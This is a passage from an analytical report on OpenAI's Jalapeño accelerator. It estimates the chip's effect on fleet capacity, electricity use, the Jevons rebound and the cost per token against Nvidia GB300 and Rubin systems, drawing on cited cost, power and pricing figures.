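Tan's figure for fiscal 2028 is over 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor. On the same growth path, OpenAI's whole fleet would grow by 4.2 gigawatts during 2028, from 5.8 to 10. Because the new chips would exceed that growth, OpenAI would have to grow faster than the path to its 2030 target, remove other chips, or leave some of the new ones unused until it has buildings for them. An efficiency gain for 2028 can't be calculated from the Jalapeño tests, because the successor had not reached tape-out in September and has no published results.

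The SB Energy building could also be late. Faisal reports that SB Energy is discussing borrowing billions of dollars for the project at interest rates in the high teens. Broadcom had considered backing the loans, but its current role is unclear. The chips could also be installed elsewhere, so a failure of these talks would not necessarily delay the rest of the chips.

### Jalapeño beside OpenAI's other orders

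OpenAI has arranged much more capacity with other suppliers. 鲍 and 张 count contracts with Oracle for 6 gigawatts, most of them for sites still in development, and 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. OpenAI has also promised Microsoft another $250 billion in cloud spending, without saying when. These commitments run over different periods, and some of the figures are for buildings rather than chips, so their sum would not be reliable. But Broadcom's 1.3 gigawatts is less than a quarter of the Oracle contracts alone.

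The closest comparison is the 457 megawatts of AMD chips that the cloud company TensorWave will supply. Dina reports that the first of these should come online in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028, with OpenAI as the only tenant. Much of this capacity could therefore be running before Jalapeño arrives in large numbers.

If Jalapeños do 1.3 times as much work per watt as GB300s, all 1.3 gigawatts of them would do the work of 1.69 gigawatts of GB300s, a difference of 390 megawatts. The efficiency gain alone would therefore be equivalent to a little less power than the TensorWave contract covers. OpenAI has had trouble finding that much extra power, but 390 megawatts would not transform a company that expects to run several gigawatts.

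OpenAI says it will continue to "widely deploy" accelerators from Nvidia and others for training and inference. Friar also values Jalapeño as a credible alternative when OpenAI negotiates with suppliers. The fleet formula doesn't include that benefit, which would exist even if OpenAI installed relatively few of the chips.

### Whether electricity use falls

For a fixed amount of work, the headline ratios imply that the Jalapeño chip uses 33 to 47 percent less energy than the GB300 chip. At rack level, the saving falls to 13 to 20 percent on DeepSeek and 6 to 13 percent on Kimi.

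In the 300-megawatt building, Jalapeño racks could do the same DeepSeek work as GB300 racks using 240 to 260 megawatts instead of 300. If OpenAI left the other 40 to 60 megawatts unused all year, it would save between 0.35 and 0.5 terawatt-hours. Epoch AI says 1.9 gigawatts could power about 1.5 million American homes, so 60 megawatts could power about 47,000.

OpenAI has little reason to leave the power unused. Tan estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI could each earn $30 billion a year from every gigawatt they deploy. That is a supplier's optimistic figure, but at that rate OpenAI would forgo $1.8 billion a year by leaving 60 megawatts idle. In its August post, OpenAI says the chip can help it "serve more demand" but does not promise lower electricity use.

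The chip's efficiency hardly affects a full building's total electricity use. OpenAI will install as many racks as the power connection allows, whichever chip they contain, so a more efficient chip produces more tokens from about the same electricity. The building could use somewhat less than its limit if demand falls at night or the chips draw less than their ratings, but both could happen with GB300s too.

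Efficiency could still lower electricity use by letting OpenAI build fewer sites. Whether it does depends on how much demand grows in response.

### The Jevons paradox

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain's total coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient. The engines made steam power cheaper, so factories, mines and railways put it to more uses. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain a rebound effect. When the extra use exceeds the original saving, they call it the Jevons paradox.

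Suppose a chip does 1.25 times as much work per watt, so each token takes 20 percent less energy. If cheaper tokens then lead customers to use 10 percent more of them, total energy use is 0.8 × 1.1, or 88 percent of what it was. The extra use reduces the saving from 20 percent to 12 percent. If customers use 25 percent more tokens, total energy use is the same as before, and if they use more than that, it rises.

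The break-even point is simple: demand has to grow by the same factor as work per watt.

| Gain in work per watt | Energy saved per token | Demand growth that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.06 (Kimi, racks, low estimate) | 6% | 6% |
| 1.25 (DeepSeek, racks, high estimate) | 20% | 25% |
| 1.5 (bottom of the headline range) | 33% | 50% |
| 1.9 (top of the headline range) | 47% | 90% |

These thresholds apply to work that moves entirely to Jalapeño. For the whole fleet, the threshold is the added output from the fleet formula. If Jalapeños make up 300 megawatts of a 3-gigawatt fleet, a gain of 1.3 produces a saving that 3 percent growth in work would use up. At a gain of 1.67, it would take growth of about 7 percent.

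OpenAI would pass those thresholds quickly. If demand grows by 74 percent a year, in line with the capacity target for 2030, it will rise by 3 percent in about 20 days and by 7 percent in 43 days. At the recent rate of tripling each year, this would take half as long. Even if OpenAI moved all its inference to Jalapeño at the headline gain of 1.67, growth of 74 percent a year would cancel the saving in about 11 months.

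Friar invokes the paradox in her August post and presents it as good news. She argues that cheaper intelligence makes more jobs worth doing. For example, a company could review every contract instead of a sample, or run financial scenarios continuously. She doesn't discuss the electricity this extra work would take, but doing more work on the same chips uses more of it.

However, rapid growth alone doesn't prove that efficiency caused it. People may use more AI because the models have improved or because their employers have adopted it. That growth would have happened with GB300s too, and would have needed more power than with Jalapeño chips. For the Jevons paradox to hold strictly, the efficiency gain itself has to cause enough new use to cancel the saving.

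Lower electricity costs per token look unlikely, on their own, to increase demand enough to cancel the electricity saving. If, for example, electricity makes up a fifth of the price of a token, a 1.3-fold gain in performance per watt lowers the price by less than 5 percent. Demand would have to rise by 30 percent to cancel the saving, or about 5.5 percent for each 1 percent fall in price.

The paradox is more plausible when power is scarce. OpenAI may be turning away work, limiting customers' use or delaying products because it lacks capacity. If so, customers who are already waiting would use the extra output from a more efficient chip, even without a price cut. Faster responses could also create uses that barely existed before, such as agents that work through hundreds of steps while a person waits. Neither effect depends much on the price of electricity.

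### Energy per query and total use

Google's energy use per prompt has fallen while its total electricity use has risen. In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. Yet its data centers used 27 percent more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. The two periods overlap only partly, and those data centers also run search, video and cloud services. Still, the 33-fold improvement is far larger than anything OpenAI reports for Jalapeño at peak throughput, and it did not prevent Google's total from rising.

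OpenAI's own figures show that energy per query is a poor guide to its total electricity use. Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, without explaining how he had calculated it. That summer, OpenAI said users were sending about 2.5 billion prompts a day. Multiplying the two gives 850 megawatt-hours a day, an average of about 35 megawatts, compared with the 600 megawatts of capacity OpenAI had at the start of 2025 and the 1,900 it had at the end.

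So ordinary chat prompts, counted Altman's way, would account for less than 6 percent of even the smaller figure. The rest presumably went to training, research, business customers, longer reasoning and agent tasks, and spare capacity. A chip that halved the energy used by each chat prompt would have saved about 18 megawatts, while OpenAI added 1,300 megawatts of capacity during the year.

There is less evidence on energy per task for 2026. Friar reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, set a new high on a coding-agent index while using 54 percent fewer output tokens than another leading model. Fewer tokens normally mean less energy, but this comparison with a competitor doesn't show how OpenAI's own energy per task has changed. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that the IT power at Abilene alone has quadrupled since the end of 2025.

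OpenAI's plans also suggest that it doesn't expect Jalapeño to lower its electricity use. 鲍 and 张 write that the company raised its forecast for cloud spending in July 2026, when it already had working samples of the chip and knew roughly how efficient they were. Higher spending could partly reflect higher prices, so it doesn't measure electricity directly. But in December Faisal still gives the company's target as 30 gigawatts by 2030, which OpenAI would have had a reason to lower if it expected to need less power.

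## Working out the effect on the cost of inference

The cost of a token depends on what an accelerator costs per hour and how many tokens it produces in that hour:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost per accelerator ÷ millions of tokens per hour

The hourly cost is the total cost of ownership (TCO), which includes the price of the hardware spread over its working life, its share of the data center, electricity and operation. Ibarra and colleagues estimate it at $1.84 for a GB200, $2.36 for a GB300 and $3.57 for a Rubin. These are the owner's costs, not rental prices.

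At its peak on DeepSeek R1, a GB300 processes 16,493 mixed tokens per second, or 59.4 million an hour. At $2.36 an hour, that is about 4.0 cents per million mixed tokens. A request of 9,000 tokens costs 0.036 cents, so a dollar pays for about 2,800 of them. Charging the whole cost to the output tokens, as Ibarra and colleagues do, gives 36 cents per million for the same work.

### Why real costs are higher

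Four cents is a minimum for this model and software, because it assumes the chip is always full and no user needs a fast answer. The table uses GB300 results on DeepSeek from earlier sections to show the effect of giving users faster responses.

| Speed per user | Speculative decoding | Tokens/s per GB300 | Cost per million mixed tokens (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput | No | 16,493 | 4.0 cents |
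| 93 tokens/s | Presumably | 12,534 | 5.2 cents |
| 162 tokens/s | Presumably | 5,394 | 12 cents |
| 169 tokens/s | No | 165 | $3.97 |

Idle time also raises the cost per token. Most of a chip's hourly cost stays the same whether or not it is in use, so a chip that is busy half the time costs nearly twice as much per token as one that is always busy. Some idle time is unavoidable because, as Shan and colleagues point out, traffic changes during the day.

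OpenAI also rents nearly all its capacity, so it pays the owner's profit. Rents can rise even when the cost of ownership doesn't. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reported that one-year rental prices for Nvidia's older H100 had risen 40 percent since October 2025. If a GB300 serving users at 93 tokens per second were in use only half the time and the rental markup were 30 percent, the cost would rise from 5.2 to about 14 cents.

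Software makes a larger difference than any of these. Nishball and colleagues show the same B300 chip producing about 1,000, 8,000 or 14,000 tokens per second on DeepSeek R1, depending on how many of three software techniques the operator uses. At the GB300's hourly cost, the cost per million tokens falls from 66 cents at the lowest speed to 5 cents at the highest. OpenAI's models may also need more or less computing per token than DeepSeek R1, and OpenAI doesn't publish their size.

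### How small the power bill is

A GB300 needs 2.12 kilowatts of all-in utility power. Multiplying that by the price of electricity gives the hourly power bill, assuming the chip draws the full amount all the time.

| Industrial electricity price | Cents per kWh | GB300 power bill per hour (calculated) | Share of $2.36 (calculated) | Saving from 40% less energy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
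| Texas, December 2025 | 6.67 | 14 cents | 6.0% | 2.4% |
| United States, December 2025 | 8.53 | 18 cents | 7.7% | 3.1% |
| United States, August 2026 | 9.64 | 20 cents | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The first two prices come from YCharts' *Texas Electric Utility Industrial Retail Price* and *US Average Retail Price of Electricity in the Industrial Sector*. The third comes from the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), which also reports that the price had risen 7.3 percent in a year. A summer month is not typical, so the middle row is probably the best guide to a whole year. The shares are approximate because SemiAnalysis' hourly cost already includes electricity at an unstated price.

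Electricity makes up less than a tenth of the cost of a token, so Jalapeño's 40 percent energy saving on DeepSeek lowers that cost by only about 3 percent. This estimate uses rated package power. At rack level, the energy saving is 13 to 20 percent, which lowers the cost by 1 to 1.5 percent, or about 0.05 cents per million tokens.

Epoch AI's figures for Abilene suggest that 2.12 kilowatts per GB300 is about right. The first building there has 103 megawatts of IT power for about 50,000 GB200s, or 2.06 kilowatts each before cooling. If a GB300 needed 2.3 kilowatts instead of 2.12, electricity's share of the cost would rise by less than one percentage point.

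A 40 percent energy saving would lower the cost of a token by 10 percent only if electricity made up a quarter of that cost, which would require a price of about 34 cents per kilowatt-hour, four times the national average for industry. On-site generation may cost more than grid power, but probably not that much more.

### The hourly cost Jalapeño has to beat

A larger saving would have to come from cheaper hardware. On DeepSeek, a Jalapeño package does 83 percent of the work of a GB300, so its tokens are cheaper only if it costs less than about $1.97 an hour, which is 83 percent of the GB300's hourly cost. This break-even cost changes with the model, the rival chip and the speed.

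| Comparison | Jalapeño's work per package relative to the rival | Rival's hourly cost | Break-even cost for Jalapeño (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, peak, GB300 | 83% | $2.36 | $1.97 |
| The same, with speculative decoding on the GB300 only | 75% | $2.36 | $1.77 |
| Kimi K2.5, peak, GB300 | 77% | $2.36 | $1.81 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, peak, GB200 | 111% | $1.84 | $2.04 |
| DeepSeek R1, 162 to 169 tokens/s per user, GB300 with speculative decoding | 159% | $2.36 | $3.75 |

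At an hourly cost of $2.50, for example, Jalapeño would cost more than the GB300 for bulk work but a third less for fast responses. The revised B0 silicon would raise each break-even cost by up to 25 percent if the gain comes as extra throughput.

The GB200 is sometimes harder to beat on cost than the GB300. On Kimi, the GB300 does 11 percent more work than the GB200 at 64 tokens per second per user but costs 28 percent more per hour. If the same performance gap holds at peak throughput, Jalapeño would have to cost less than about $1.57 an hour to beat the GB200.

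### What is known about Jalapeño's cost

OpenAI has not published the chip's cost, and SemiAnalysis sells its estimate to subscribers. The public evidence is one comparison with Rubin and some information about the main components of the cost.

Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño and Rubin produce almost the same number of output tokens per dollar. They again used Rubin's unverified July results. Only Rubin had speculative decoding on, so Jalapeño's cost per token should fall once OpenAI turns it on there too.

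Ibarra and colleagues found that tokens cost about a third less on Rubin than on the GB200 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about two thirds less at 200 to 250. If Jalapeño matches Rubin at those speeds, it would bring the same savings over the GB200, a third in ordinary use and two thirds in fast use. Both are far larger than any possible saving on electricity.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of Jalapeño's hourly cost:

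1. At 350 tokens per second per user, Rubin produces 70,703 output tokens per second per megawatt, at $4.18 per million.
2. At $3.57 an hour, that cost implies 237 output tokens per second for each Rubin, and therefore about 3.4 kilowatts of utility power per chip.
3. A Jalapeño needs an estimated 1.38 to 1.55 kilowatts. If the two chips do equal work per megawatt and per dollar, their hourly costs must be in proportion to their power, which puts Jalapeño at $1.47 to $1.65.
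4. Shan and colleagues found Jalapeño ahead per megawatt. A lead of 20 percent, for example, would raise the estimate to between $1.76 and $1.98.

If SemiAnalysis assumed only 1.06 kilowatts per Jalapeño, as its GPT-OSS comparison might suggest, step 3 gives $1.13. The plausible range is therefore about $1.10 to $2.00. Jalapeño's bulk tokens on DeepSeek would cost about 40 percent less than the GB300's at the low end and slightly more at the high end. At a middle value of $1.50, they would cost 24 percent less.

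#### Margins and memory

Much of any saving would come from paying a smaller markup. Nishball and colleagues put Nvidia's gross margin on its systems in the mid-70s. A seller's price is

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

so at a margin of 75 percent, hardware that costs $1,000 to make sells for $4,000. Shan and colleagues say Broadcom's margins are lower than Nvidia's, though still high. At an assumed 60 percent, the same hardware would sell for $2,500, or 37.5 percent less. If the accelerator made up half of the hourly cost, the total would fall by about 19 percent.

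Shan and colleagues add that a cheaper supplier isn't enough, since Meta and Microsoft have worked on their own chips for longer with little success. A chip still has to do enough work to justify the other costs of running it, including the hosts, the network and the building. Networking between the Jalapeños accounts for only about 10 percent of the cost of the system.

The cost of memory could offset part of the saving. Nishball and colleagues reported in May 2026 that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year. Jalapeño and the GB300 need nearly the same amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the same peak output, so a price rise affects both, but perhaps not equally, because Jalapeño uses newer HBM4 and Nvidia is a much larger buyer. Nishball and colleagues think Nvidia probably gets preferential prices on the memory for its host processors, and it may on HBM too. However, Nvidia applied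 its usual margin of about 75 percent to the host memory in the GB300, so its customers pay about four times what that memory costs Nvidia. OpenAI's terms for Jalapeño's memory are not public.

#### Development spending

OpenAI also has to recover the cost of designing the chip, which the blog Live in the Future estimates at $350 million to $600 million. This outside estimate is rough, but it is good enough to show how much the design cost per chip depends on the number of chips made.

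| Chips built | Development cost per chip (calculated) | Added to the hourly cost over four years (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 71,000 to 80,000 (100 MW) | $4,400 to $8,500 | 12 to 24 cents |
| 920,000 to 1.03 million (1.3 GW) | $340 to $650 | 1 to 2 cents |

At Broadcom's planned volume for fiscal 2027, development would hardly affect the cost of a token, even if the estimate of its cost were several times too low. If OpenAI built only enough chips for 100 megawatts, development could cost as much per hour as electricity.

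The same blog reports that Broadcom's Hock Tan said Jalapeño costs about 50 percent less per token than current GPUs. The claim is second-hand, comes from a supplier, and doesn't specify the AI model or the GPU. To halve the GB300's cost per token on bulk DeepSeek work, Jalapeño would have to cost about 98 cents an hour, which is below the range estimated here. The claim is more plausible for fast responses, where $1.88 an hour would be low enough.

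### What scarce power is worth

When OpenAI can't get more megawatts, efficiency is worth more than the savings on its electricity bill. A less efficient chip costs a little more to run, and if a site's power is fixed, the site also produces fewer tokens for OpenAI to sell.

Epoch AI estimates that Abilene cost $31.2 billion for 824 megawatts of IT power, or about $38 million per megawatt. Nishball and colleagues give a similar $37.4 per watt for the GB300, although the two estimates may not include the same things. For 300 megawatts of Jalapeño racks, the value of the efficiency gain on DeepSeek can be estimated in two ways:

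- *By the power bill.* GB300 racks would need 45 to 75 megawatts more to do the same work. At 8.53 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $34 million to $56 million a year, before cooling.
- *By the cost of building.* At $38 million per megawatt, another 45 to 75 megawatts of GB300 capacity would cost $1.7 billion to $2.8 billion, and OpenAI would have to wait for it.

The second amount is about 50 times the first. The second amount isn't a net saving, since most of the cost of a data center is hardware and the Jalapeños cost money too. But the comparison shows that needing fewer sites matters far more than using less electricity.

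Revenue can be included as well. One megawatt of rack power can run about 529 GB300s, which cost $1,249 an hour in total, or 795 Jalapeños, which do 1.25 times as much work. OpenAI earns more from the Jalapeños as long as the hourly cost of each stays below

(GB300 cost per megawatt + 0.25 × revenue per megawatt) ÷ 795

where revenue per megawatt is what the GB300s would earn in an hour.

| Yearly revenue from a megawatt of GB300s | Revenue per hour | Most that a Jalapeño can cost per hour (calculated) |
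|---|---|---|
| $10.9 million (GB300s break even) | $1,249 | $1.97 |
| $20 million | $2,283 | $2.29 |
| $30 million | $3,425 | $2.66 |

When the GB300s only break even, the limit is still $1.97. As computing becomes more profitable, OpenAI can pay more for an efficient chip, because the extra tokens earn more than they cost. At Tan's estimate of $30 million per megawatt, Jalapeño could cost more per hour than a GB300, despite doing less work, and still be the better choice for a full site.

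Tan's figure is probably too high for OpenAI now. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI ended September with roughly $50 billion in annualized revenue. Dividing that by the estimated 2.5 to 5.7 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026 gives annual revenue of $9 million to $20 million per megawatt. Some of that power goes to training, so revenue per megawatt of inference is higher than this average. But extra tokens would bring in revenue at the average rate only if customers are waiting to buy them at current prices. If OpenAI has to cut prices to sell them, or if chips become scarcer than power, the gain per watt is worth less.

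### Other ways to cut the cost of a token

Jalapeño is one of several ways for OpenAI to lower its costs, and not the largest.

| Change | Reduction in cost per token (calculated unless noted) |
|---|---|
| Jalapeño's lower power bill alone, compared with a GB300 | 1 to 3% |
| Jalapeño at an assumed $1.50 an hour, DeepSeek R1 at peak throughput | 24% |
| Keeping chips busy 70% of the time instead of 50% | 29% |
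| Speculative decoding on a GB300 at peak throughput | 10% |
| Speculative decoding, Shan and colleagues' general estimate | 67 to 80% |
| All three software techniques on a B300, compared with none | 93% |
| Replacing an H100 with a GB300, both well tuned | 90 to 95% |

Shan and colleagues estimate that speculative decoding cuts the cost per token by a factor of 3 to 5, though the table shows a much smaller saving on bulk work. OpenAI can use the technique on its existing hardware, without adding chips or sites.

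The last row uses figures from Nishball and colleagues, who found that a GB300 produces 17 times as many tokens as an H100, or 32 times as many if the GB300 uses 4-bit arithmetic. The GB300 costs only about 70 percent more per hour. If OpenAI still uses H100s for inference, replacing them with almost any current chip would save more than choosing Jalapeño over a GB300.

These savings overlap, so multiplying them would exaggerate the total. OpenAI has probably made many of the software improvements already, but Jalapeño could lower costs further even after the software is well tuned.

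OpenAI may also benefit from Jalapeño without running it. TechInsights, like Friar, describes the chip as leverage in negotiations with suppliers. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a 1 percent price cut across all of it would save about $500 million that year.

That leverage may be limited. Nishball and colleagues say Nvidia charges all kinds of customers similar prices for GPUs and varies its prices more for networking equipment. They also argue that Nvidia could raise its prices without losing demand. A customer with its own chip might therefore get better terms on switches or delivery dates than on GPU prices.

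### Whether customers or OpenAI keep the savings

Friar wrote that OpenAI would "carry those efficiency gains through to users". OpenAI's technical post of the same day said the chip could improve "operating leverage", meaning that revenue would grow faster than the cost of serving customers. Both statements can be true if OpenAI passes on only part of the saving.

Suppose OpenAI spends 67 cents to produce tokens that it sells for $1.00, a gross margin of 33 percent. If the cost falls by 10 percent, to about 60 cents, OpenAI could keep its price and raise its margin to 40 percent, or cut the price to 90 cents and keep the same margin. A price of 95 cents would give customers a smaller cut and raise the margin to about 37 percent.

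OpenAI's recent prices moved in both directions.

| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Price cut by 80% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Price cut by 20% |
| Early September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, against $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Late September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $2 and $10, less than half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol |
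| Late September 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50, half the price of its predecessor or less |

iClarified's *OpenAI Cuts GPT-5.6 Luna Pricing by 80%, Terra by 20%* (2026) reports the July cuts, and Caixin's *OpenAI推出新模型GPT‑6 Astra API提价* ("OpenAI launches new model GPT-6 Astra and raises API prices", 2026) gives the flagship's price. Franzen (2026) reported the late September prices in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* and wrote that OpenAI credited them to better inference and caching.

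OpenAI made all these price changes before it had deployed any Jalapeños, and some of the cuts are larger than the chip's hardware savings are likely to be. A price cut in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that Jalapeño had lowered costs. The changes do suggest that any savings might go to customers of OpenAI's cheaper models, who have more alternatives. OpenAI lowered prices for those models and charged more for its most capable one.

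Nishball and colleagues argue that competition won't force the leading laboratories to pass on all their savings, because customers will pay for the best models and no company has enough computing capacity to serve everyone. They estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38 percent to over 70 percent because its tokens became cheaper to produce. Anthropic had cut the list price of its Opus models by two thirds, but the average price of its tokens still rose as customers moved to Opus from the cheaper Sonnet. Customers also often pay much less than the list price. Opus 4.7 is listed at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but they estimate that it costs customers 99 cents per million tokens on agent work, because most of those tokens are cached input sold at a discount.

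OpenAI's margins have improved similarly, though published figures measure different things. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* reports that the share of revenue left after the server costs of paying users rose from about 35 percent in January 2024 to about 70 percent in October 2025. Sacra, a company that researches private businesses, puts OpenAI's overall gross margin at 33 percent. An earlier estimate in Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* was about 30 percent, based on $6 billion of revenue and $4 billion of inference costs. These last two figures are most likely lower because they include the cost of serving free ChatGPT users.

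AI News (2026) describes the 33 percent as profit after operating expenses, which can't be right for a company that spends more than twice its revenue. Dina reports that OpenAI's adjusted operating margin was −109 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The margin improved from −150 percent in the second quarter, but the loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Bloomberg's sources credited "aggressive price cuts", among other things, for the quarter's revenue growth of almost 50 percent, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep lowering some prices even while it loses money.

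Jalapeño is unlikely to change those losses much at first. Sacra puts OpenAI's projected inference cost for 2026 at $14.1 billion. If Jalapeño handled a tenth of that work at 30 percent lower cost, OpenAI would save about $420 million a year, or 1 percent of its annualized third-quarter loss. The saving from electricity alone would be about $40 million, even at the full 3 percent. Moving all inference to the chip at the same 30 percent reduction would save $4.2 billion a year.

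OpenAI may gain more by charging extra for faster responses than from either saving. It says Jalapeño can run an "ultra-fast" mode as efficiently as existing systems run a fast one. When Jalapeño serves DeepSeek at 169 tokens per second per user, each token costs about 1.6 times as much as at peak throughput. Anthropic charges six times the regular price for the fast version of Opus, according to Nishball and colleagues. If OpenAI could charge even three times its regular price for speed, its profit per token would rise considerably, and customers would get faster answers instead of lower prices.
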